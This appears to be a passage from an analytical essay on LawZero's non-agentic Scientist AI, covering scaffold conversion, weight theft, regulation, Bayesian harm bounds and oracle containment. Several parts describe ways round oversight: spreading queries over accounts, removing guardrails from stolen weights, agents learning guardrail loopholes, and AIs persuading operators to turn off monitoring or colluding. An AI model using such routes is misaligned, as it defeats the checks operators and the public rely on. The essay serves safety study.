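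These rules would block the most direct way to build an agent, which is to ask what an agent would do next and then do it. They would not block System B, the script that carries out whichever procedure is most likely to restore power. Its questions are factual and mention no agent, and the script could run on the user's own computer, where the developer cannot see it. The guardrail would withhold an answer only if it estimated that releasing the answer would make the designated harm sufficiently more likely.

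The developer's records of past queries could help, because an automated loop often leaves a recognisable pattern. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail to consider these queries. A script that plans 20 steps by comparing 50 options at each step needs 1,000 queries, far more than most people would type in a day. But if the user has an ordinary language model narrow each set to five options, the script needs only 100 queries, and the user could spread them over several accounts.

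A customer who can query the Predictor without restriction writes the scaffold and can leave out the guardrail. The developer can still keep logs, inspect the customer's software if the contract allows it, and end the service. The customer cannot change the weights. If the Predictor was honest before, it will remain honest inside the customer's agent, and any goal the agent pursues will have come from outside the Predictor, where an inspector has a reasonable chance of finding it.

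Once the weights are released or stolen, most of these safeguards are lost. Whoever holds a copy can write a scaffold without the guardrail, and no one else can see the queries or withdraw the copy. The holder can also retrain the model. The argument that all copies share the same dispositions applies only to exact copies, and reinforcement learning could give a modified copy the goals that LawZero's method was meant to keep out. Losing control of the weights therefore threatens both the claim that the weights are non-agentic and the claim that the deployed system is.

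Bengio and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that regulations and treaties can reduce but not eliminate the risk of hostile actors turning a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent. They mention this as one reason people might want a safe superintelligent agent, which could defend them against a rogue one. So even a Scientist AI that works as intended may not remove the need to learn how to build safe agents.

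### Agents built by accident

Some operators will build an agent without meaning to, such as a company that gradually automates the actions recommended in a daily report. *Tools want to become agents* describes another route, in which somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be uniquely good at the job, so the best plan may involve using it as an agent.

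For example, an electricity company might ask an honest predictor to compare three ways of shortening blackouts: hiring 20 engineers, replacing old transformers, or automatically starting whichever procedure the predictor ranks highest. If the company usually loses an hour waiting for approval, the third option may have the highest chance of success. The predictor would report this without preferring any option. Managers who followed the ranking would then build System B on the advice of a non-agentic model.

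Despite the title, this argument does not require tools to want anything. It also suggests that better training would not help, since the answer is already correct. The remedy has to come from how people choose which harms to check for and how they approve changes. Bengio and colleagues (2026) include loss of human oversight among the harmful events they consider, which could happen if the system persuades its operators to disable monitoring. A guardrail that checks for this event might withhold the third option's score. If the designers had listed only explosions, the guardrail would have no basis for withholding the score unless automation made explosions more likely.

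The company could also require a review whenever someone connects the predictor to new equipment or feeds its results into the next query. This rule would catch many agents built by accident, but only if employees realised that even a small convenience, such as a script that saves them from copying and pasting, was a change worth reviewing.

### The pressure to remove people from the loop

Companies that understand the risk may still have good commercial reasons to build agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outperform tools both economically and in intelligence.

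The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits how much a process can gain from speeding up the others. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. If a predictor evaluates a switching operation in one second and an engineer takes a minute to approve it, making the predictor instantaneous saves one second out of 61, while removing the engineer saves 60. As models get faster, the human step accounts for a growing share of the delay.

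Keeping the engineer may also achieve less than it seems to. Gwern points to "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. By around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games. People who can no longer judge a machine's recommendations tend to approve them, so their approval provides little protection.

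If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* adds that AI companies are deliberately making their models more agentic because customers want this. This is hard to dispute, since a customer who wants power restored has limited use for a list of probabilities.

The argument about intelligence is less convincing as an objection to the Scientist AI. Gwern reasons that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useful. Agents can also learn more efficiently by choosing which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run. But this notion of agency is so broad that it includes attention mechanisms, which let a network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. A model can do that without preferring any outcome in the outside world, and a readable scaffold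 can make some of the other choices. Real experiments are a harder case, because an AI allowed to choose and perform them can affect events.

A natural reply to the economic argument is that being able to choose whether to build an agent is itself an advantage. Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes, described a tool as software that calculates the best action and displays it, and an agent as software that calculates that action and carries it out. As long as these steps are separate, programmers can decide which version to build. A model with goals of its own offers less choice, because its answers may be distorted to serve those goals even if programmers leave out the second step. With an honest Predictor, a hospital can have a question-answering service while a grid company builds an agent with a stated goal and a risk limit.

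Economic pressure may lead most operators to choose agents, but they would still benefit from starting with a model that has no hidden goals. An agent built from such a model could also be easier to correct, since changing its goal would mean editing code instead of retraining a network that might resist the change.

Without its guardrail, LawZero's Predictor could reduce the danger from hidden goals but increase the danger from misuse. LawZero acknowledges that the Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle but is not motivated to uphold that principle. An unguarded Predictor would answer a terrorist's questions as honestly as a doctor's, whereas a language model trained to refuse harmful requests would at least hinder a careless attacker.

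### Whether weights can resist conversion

Someone with a copy of the weights can turn a non-agentic model into an agent by retraining it or by writing a scaffold around it. Research on tamper resistance mainly addresses retraining.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The researchers then tried to teach the models about biological weapons by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens, or roughly 3,000 books. They were more resistant than the alternatives in every case but one.

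Safeguards added after pretraining were more fragile than filtering. Some weakened even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text, while the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. Filtering worked even better when combined with these safeguards.

However, *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool. A scaffold can therefore fill a gap in the model's knowledge without changing its weights. An attacker would still need to find the information, which is hard if it is scarce but easy if it is on the internet.

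Filtering training data is probably less effective against hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill. A developer could remove every example of an attack, but a model that understands software well could still work out many attacks.

Turning a Predictor into an agent may require even less specialised knowledge. Let *P*(*G* | *a*) be the probability of reaching a goal *G* after an action *a*. A scaffold can pursue *G* by querying the Predictor for *P*(*G* | *a*) for each available action and carrying out the action with the highest probability. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the Predictor bad at judging whether plans will work, which would also make it useless to a scientist choosing a treatment or an engineer designing a bridge.

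The guardrail can reject procedure 3 only because the Predictor estimates a 30% chance of serious harm. Someone who wants an explosion can get the same estimate for each procedure and choose the one with the highest. Changing the weights so that the Predictor can't give these estimates would disable the guardrail as well as the attack. Filtering has a similar drawback, since a Predictor that lacks information about a toxin may fail to recognise a plan to produce it.

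A developer could release a filtered Predictor and keep an unfiltered one on its own servers as a guardrail. The released copy would be less useful for making weapons until somebody supplied the missing information, but it could still run System B, which needs no secret knowledge. The developer could also encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved hardware with an approved scaffold. This would make stolen weights harder to use, but would not protect them once somebody extracted them in decrypted form.

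### Legal barriers and the European rules

Because of gaps like these, Bengio and colleagues want laws and treaties as well as technical measures. The European Union's AI Act already distinguishes between models and systems. According to its recitals, an AI model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface.

The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, including providing documentation to companies that build on the models. It treats a model with especially advanced capabilities as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the systemic risks and protect it against theft. Publishing the weights does not remove these duties.

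The strictest duties for systems depend mainly on their intended use. An AI safety component in the electricity supply is high-risk under the Act whether or not anyone considers it an agent. A company that built System B might therefore face demanding requirements for risk management and human oversight, even if the model it bought was entirely non-agentic.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act, is closer to the distinctions that matter for the Predictor. Its safety chapter separates three sources of systemic risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as pursuing goals or resisting changes to them. Affordances cover much of the model's setting, including its access to tools, how much human oversight it has, how the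 developer releases it, and how easily someone could steal it or remove its safeguards.

The Code thus makes the enforcement problem part of the developer's assessment of a model. Under the Code, developers should also evaluate models with scaffolds and tools comparable to those users and attackers would have. Evidence that a Predictor had no goals would count in its favour when the developer assessed its propensities. But if the Code applied, the developer would presumably still have to test what happened when someone ran the Predictor in a loop.

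It is not certain that the Code would apply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the ability to generate language, images or video as one indicator that a model is general-purpose. A Predictor that returned only probabilities might not meet this indicator, though the Explainer, which writes statements, probably would. The guidelines are only indicative, and the Act's definition depends on how general a model is.

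These rules work best on companies that sell openly in Europe and would be hurt by penalties. Someone who has stolen the weights will not comply with requirements such as filing a risk assessment. The law can still deter people, but it can probably do the most to prevent this kind of conversion by requiring developers to protect the weights from theft.

### LawZero's own plans for agents

LawZero does not intend to keep the Predictor out of every agent. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says one aim is to explore how a trustworthy non-agentic AI could serve as a foundation for safe agents. In July 2026, LawZero said its current research was moving toward agentic extensions. It has published no safety case for them, and Bengio and colleagues list such a case as future work. According to Be Giant, the Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' systems.

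If some agents built on the Predictor are acceptable, enforcement by LawZero would require an inspector to decide whether a scaffold's goals and limits are adequate, not just whether a customer has built an agent. The 2026 paper requires every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria, but Bengio and colleagues leave open which requirements acceptable scaffolds in general would have to meet.

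One difficulty is deciding what an agent should do when the guardrail rejects its next action. A question-answering system can usually stay silent, but an agent restarting an electricity grid might be three steps into a five-step procedure. Stopping there could be more dangerous than continuing, for example if stopping had a 4% chance of damaging equipment and continuing had a 2% chance. Bengio and colleagues note that agents need a conservative default action or policy for such situations. Designers would have to find one for every stage at which the agent might have to stop.

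Searching for good plans also makes the guardrail more likely to fail. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans that each have a 5% chance of serious harm, and the guardrail allows plans with an estimated risk below 1%. If the Predictor wrongly puts the risk below 1% for one plan in 200, about five dangerous plans will pass. The agent may then pick one of them because it has the best chance of reaching the goal. This can happen even if the Predictor has no hidden goal, because searching many plans can turn up its ordinary errors.

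In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Using the same Predictor for planning and checking would meet this requirement, but the planner and the guardrail would then have the same blind spots. Separately trained Predictors might make different mistakes, but developers would have to train and secure more than one set of weights.

If LawZero succeeds, its agents could make enforcement easier because companies could buy a safe product instead of building their own. The agents could also make conversion easier for anyone who obtained both the weights and the scaffold, since raising the risk limit is enough to turn System C into System B. LawZero could stop customers from raising the limit if it ran the agents on its own servers, but not if it gave them a copy to run themselves.

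## Which claim each use of a Scientist AI needs

The same Predictor could fail in different ways depending on whether it is checking another company's agent, answering a chemist's questions or helping restart an electricity grid. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues named three main uses for a Scientist AI: helping human scientists, guarding against unsafe agents, and helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely. Operators could also put the Predictor inside an agent, and its developer could publish the weights or someone could steal them.

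The claims about the weights, the system and enforcement do not cover everything these uses depend on. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, so a safety argument may also need the claim that it judges harm accurately enough for the decision at hand. For a query *x* with true probability *t*(*x*), suppose the Predictor reports

*f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) + *e*(*x*) + *d*(*x*),

where *e* is ordinary error from missing data or too little computation, and *d* is distortion in favour of some outcome. The claim about the weights is that *d* is zero. The claim about accuracy is that *e* is small enough. A test that compares reports with known outcomes measures only the sum of the two, and only for the queries in the test.

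A use needs a claim if it can go wrong when that claim is false and the other three are true.

### Removing one claim at a time

Suppose a grid company lets another supplier's AI agent operate its switches, and a guardrail blocks any action that a Predictor estimates has more than a 1% risk of serious harm. If the Predictor prefers the agent to succeed, it can let a harmful action through with one falsely low estimate, even if it runs on an isolated computer and the code applies the limit correctly. Confinement doesn't prevent this because the company installed the guardrail so that the Predictor's estimates would determine what the agent does.

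The guardrail also fails if some actions never reach it. If the agent takes 10,000 actions a month and 1% of them go through a maintenance tool that nobody connected to the guardrail, 100 actions a month go unchecked. The company therefore needs a claim about the system, but it cannot claim that the system is not an agent, because the system contains one. Even if nothing distorts the Predictor's estimates, it may let a dangerous action through because it has no data on a certain kind of fault.

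Enforcement matters less for this guardrail, because a stolen copy of the Predictor could do harm elsewhere without making the guardrail less effective. The exception is when an attacker privately tests millions of actions on the copy, finds one that it misjudges, and then uses that action against the guardrail.

People can catch some distortions in the answers of a question-answering service. Suppose a laboratory asks how likely each of 20 compounds is to slow a disease, then tests the three with the highest probabilities. The tests will probably reveal if the Predictor overrated any of those three, but the laboratory won't discover that it underrated a compound they didn't test. The service therefore still needs the claim about the weights, even when people check its answers.

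The laboratory also needs its chemists to keep making the decisions. If it connected the ranking to a robot that made the top compounds automatically, the robot could start a dangerous reaction even if the ranking by medical promise were honest, because nobody had asked the model about the risk of explosion. The chemists need accurate harm estimates mainly for hazards they can't recognise themselves. The enforcement claim becomes important if the service is public, since some users will write their own agent loops.

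The clearest case of an honest predictor in a reckless system is a predictor used as a component of an agent. In his talk *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asked whether an oracle could drive an agent by sampling actions that help to achieve goals, and what could go wrong even if its probabilities were perfect. System B, which always carries out the restart procedure most likely to succeed, is one example of what could go wrong. With five blackouts a year and a 30% risk of a serious accident each time, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is 83%. System C has the same weights but applies the 1% limit, which reduces that chance to 2.5%.

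An agent also needs the Predictor to be honest about success rates as well as harm. Procedures 1 and 2 are both within System C's harm limit, and they succeed 20% and 55% of the time, respectively. A Predictor that preferred procedure 1 could report a 15% success rate for procedure 2, and System C would then choose procedure 1, even though every harm estimate was correct. A customer who can edit the scaffold can also remove the harm limit.

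Once a developer publishes the weights, there is no single system to make a claim about. Careful users still need honest weights and accurate harm estimates, but neither restrains a malicious user, and accurate estimates even help one. The safety of the release therefore depends on the claim that enforcement holds for every copy, which is the hardest claim to defend.

| Use | Weights | System | Enforcement | Accuracy about harm |
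|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail for another agent | Needed | Needed: every risky action passes the check | Needed to keep copies from attackers | Needed |
| Answers for researchers | Needed where nobody tests the answer | Needed: people make the decisions | Needed if the service is public | Needed for hazards people can't recognise |
| Component inside an agent | Needed | Needed: the goal and limits are acceptable | Needed if customers can edit the scaffold | Needed |
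| Published weights | Needed by careful users | Unavailable | Needed for every copy | Needed by careful users, but helps attackers too |

Only the question-answering service has to be non-agentic as a whole. For the guardrail and the agent, the system-level claim is about which actions the scaffold allows.

### Containing an oracle that may have goals

Earlier researchers tried not to rely on the claim that the weights are non-agentic. *Thinking inside the box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines various methods of controlling question-answering oracles and finds that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that people could turn essentially any type of general AI into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the real world. In this tradition, being an oracle is a property of the deployed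 system, and the AI inside it might have any goals.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping earns it the highest possible reward, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a list of answers that its operators consider safe, such as "yes" and "no".

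The restriction weakens as answers accumulate. A five-bit message has 32 possible values, and operators might be confident that all of them are harmless. Two such messages have 1,024 combinations, some of which could be dangerous even though each message is safe on its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want operators to score each answer before asking the next question.

This method is poorly suited to a guardrail. Each decision to allow or block an action takes only one bit, but a guardrail that checks 10,000 actions produces 10,000 bits. And operators can rarely wait to see how each action turns out.

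In 2026, Bengio and colleagues contrasted their approach with this earlier work on containing a fully formed superintelligence. They want to train the AI inside the box, so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. Containment limits the damage if training goes wrong, but it can't detect false answers, which LawZero's training is meant to prevent. A developer could combine the two approaches, and the Predictor's lack of memory is already a mild form of containment.

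### The Bayesian harm bound

Even without distortion, a guardrail needs a rule for when the evidence supports several theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. If the members average their risk estimates, they may outvote the one who is right. If they always adopt the highest estimate, the true risk cannot be higher, but one alarmist can veto everything. The paper proposes adopting the highest estimate among theories that remain plausible.

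Suppose an agent wants to close a switch, and three theories could explain the condition of the equipment:

| Theory | Probability given the records | Risk of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment is sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| The switch is worn | 9% | 0.5% |
| An insulator is cracked | 1% | 30% |

The average risk is about 0.4%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would allow the action. If the insulator is cracked, the risk is 30%, so a guardrail that still includes a cracked insulator among its plausible theories would block the action.

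To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Let *τ*\* be the true theory, *P*(*τ*\*) the probability it had before any data arrived, and *δ* the chance of failure that the designers accept. If *α* < *δP*(*τ*\*), then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

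risk under *τ*\* ≤ highest risk under any theory kept,

for every action and at every moment.

The proof uses the fact that, although misleading data can lower the probability of the true theory, the chance that it ever falls below *δP*(*τ*\*) is at most *δ*. As long as it stays above that level, it is also above *α*, and because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory passes the test and stays on the list. The highest estimate on the list is then at least the true risk. This holds even if the agent's choices affect which data arrive.

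If the cracked-insulator theory started with a probability of 2% and the designers accept a 5% chance of failure, *α* must be below 0.001. If *α* were 0.05, the guardrail would drop this theory, use the worn-switch estimate of 0.5% and allow the action.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed process. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of probability and risk, which here is the cracked insulator. After enough data, that theory's risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

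They tested these guardrails in a simulated game with ten possible actions and up to 25 rounds. The game explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. The rewards have 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires *α* to be below about 0.00005. With *α* near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With *α* near 1, it rarely intervened, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion.

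For comparison, another guardrail used the true theory, so its risk estimates were exact. Explosions were still common when it allowed any action with a risk of up to 10%. That limit was too high, because twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Keeping several theories can also help if an agent can tamper with the records of harm. "Harm means an explosion" and "harm means a recorded explosion" predict the same data while the sensors work, so the data cannot show which is right. If *α* is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. It can then block the agent's first attempt to disconnect a sensor, provided that this is harmful under the right theory.

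### Whether the true theory is on the list

Like the 2026 safety case, the bound assumes realizability, meaning that the true theory is on the list. If the real danger is a fault in the control software and no theory on the list covers software, the highest estimate may be far too low.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that checking this assumption restates the safety problem. To confirm that some theory on the list describes every relevant hazard correctly, someone would have to show that the system's model of the world is adequate, and a safety guarantee was supposed to make that unnecessary.

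LawZero's 2026 paper considers every theory that language, mathematics or code can express. This makes realizability plausible, but it can require a very small *α*. Suppose each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting probability, and the true theory takes 100 bits. Its starting probability is then about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a 95% guarantee requires *α* below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would have to keep a vast number of strange theories, and for almost any action at least one of them would probably predict disaster. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

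So the objection still applies in a different form. A large enough collection can easily include the true theory, but the bound depends on how much weight the theory has there, which nobody knows.

The objection that there is no approximately correct fallback when the assumption fails is slightly overstated. For independent data, the 2024 paper notes that the probabilities then concentrate on whichever theories are closest to the truth. This fallback doesn't bound harm, however, because "closest" refers to predicting the data as a whole, and serious accidents are a tiny part of the data. Suppose the true risk of an explosion is one in a million per operation and a theory puts it at one in a billion. This mistake lowers the theory's logarithmic score by only about 0.000006 per operation on average, so the theory could easily beat one that is right about explosions but slightly wrong about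 everyday voltages.

The objection is strongest for a general-purpose AI. It is weaker for one used only on a power grid, because a grid company has a limited number of components and a long record of how they fail. Its engineers could withhold some known accidents from the training data and check whether the Predictor treats them as possible. Passing this test wouldn't prove realizability, but failing it would reveal a gap before it caused an accident.

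### Honesty without non-agency

The 2024 bound assumes only that the guardrail can calculate what the evidence supports, so it requires no assumption about whether the Predictor has goals. An appendix to the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues contains a similar result. As training brings the Predictor's probabilities closer to those the evidence supports, the risk of deploying it approaches the risk of deploying a perfect Predictor behind the same guardrail. They assume that the risk with a perfect Predictor is acceptable. They offer this result to readers who doubt their assumption that training rarely favours dangerous Predictors.

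An AI could even be honest because of its goal. The other design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, the counterfactual oracle, tries to maximise a reward. On rare occasions, chosen at random, the operators hide its answer from everyone and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. On all other occasions, the oracle gets no reward, and people read the answer after it has shut down. Its reward is

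*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the operators hid the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, and *S* is a score that is highest on average for an accurate answer. The oracle can't earn anything by manipulating readers, since it earns nothing when there are readers. Its best strategy is to answer as if nobody will ever see the answer.

The guardrail needs to be honest, and non-agency is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. A guardrail built on the counterfactual oracle would have a goal but no reason to lie. One built on the text predictor that imitates an engineer desperate to restore power might have no goal and still give false estimates.

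Non-agency still gives a reason to expect honesty in untested situations. The counterfactual oracle is honest only if it has exactly the intended goal and can't manipulate the scoring system. If training instead gave it the goal of earning rewards across many questions, it might have a reason to mislead people now to benefit later. A Predictor with no goals could not mislead people for this reason.

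Its kind of honesty can also make published forecasts inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the honest forecast, which ignores the effect of publishing, was 6, but publishing it raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

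A guardrail has to estimate what will happen if the system releases an answer, so an honest estimate that assumes nobody will read the answer could miss the harm. LawZero's guardrail avoids this problem by comparing the effects of releasing the answer with those of withholding it.

An explanation can mislead even if every probability in it is correct, when a trained component chooses which statements to present. LawZero's Explainer could list five reasons why a switch is safe, each with the correct probability, and not mention a cracked insulator. Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar example of a propagandist who uses only true news stories.

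These uses therefore all require that no trained part of the system select its outputs for their effects on the world, whether the output is a probability, an explanation or a request to search a database. This requirement covers more than honest probability estimates but doesn't rule out all goals. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor that meets it "disinterested", which describes what the safety arguments need better than "non-agentic" does.

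### What Narayanan and Kapoor's argument threatens

The missing-context argument does not affect this premise, because better training could remove a distortion without any information about the users. But it casts doubt on the inference from honest weights to a safe deployment, especially once the weights are public.

The accuracy claim is partly about the deployed system, because the Predictor's estimates depend on the context the operator supplies. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a certain kind of email comes from a phisher, and every email written for a phisher causes harm. Without more context, an honest and perfectly calibrated Predictor will report a 0.1% chance that releasing the email will cause harm, whoever requested it. More training can't improve this estimate, and because it is the same for everyone, the guardrail must release the email to everyone or to no one. Only the operator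 can supply more context, such as account histories, that could help distinguish phishers from other users.

The problem is smaller for physical hazards. When an agent proposes to close a switch, the query can describe the equipment, which has no intentions to infer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer to LawZero is probably that honest weights are never enough, and that some protections work without them. A relay cuts the power when the current gets too high, whether the Predictor was dishonest, lacked data or followed a saboteur's instructions. Engineers can test the relay directly, but nobody can yet reliably certify that a model has no hidden goals.

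LawZero's best answer is that relays protect only against harms that a simple device can detect. No relay can detect a flawed drug trial or an agent slowly persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. Defending against such harms requires judgement, and if a trained model provides that judgement, somebody has to trust its weights. As agents take on work that people can't easily check, the claim about the system will depend more on the claim about the weights.

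Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that society can rely on many imperfect defences instead of one trustworthy model. How much protection this gives depends on whether the defences fail at the same time.

### Whether safeguards fail together

If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures always coincide. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this example to argue that researchers should study which safety methods share weaknesses. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, they compare seven methods under seven conditions that might cause them to fail.

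Methods that fit easily into current training, such as reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, share almost all their weaknesses with one another. Scientist AI has among the fewest weaknesses. Dung and Mai think, for example, that a Scientist AI would not learn early in training to fake good behaviour, because such deception presumably requires agency. Its main weakness, they expect, is that it will be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which would tempt developers to use something else. They also warn that agency might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a superintelligent chatbot without goals could cause catastrophic harm.

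Dung and Mai's analysis supports using the Predictor, instead of a second conventional model, to guard a conventional agent. But most of the favourable ratings assume that the claim about the weights is true. If training gave the Predictor a goal, it might become able to deceive its developers and collude with the agent it guards. Dung and Mai also conclude that Scientist AI doesn't depend on how alignment training generalises, because it doesn't use any. This seems too generous, since the Predictor has to extend what it learns about facts to subjects where its training data contains little except people's claims.

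Safeguards with unrelated weaknesses can still fail together if an agent searches for the gaps. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action 1% of the time and the guardrail misses 1% of dangerous actions. If these failures are independent, one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous and gets through. If the agent has learned which dangerous actions the guardrail misses and proposes only those, the rate is one in 100. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Operators could make such learning harder by keeping the guardrail's decisions out of the agent's training and stopping the agent after a few rejected proposals.
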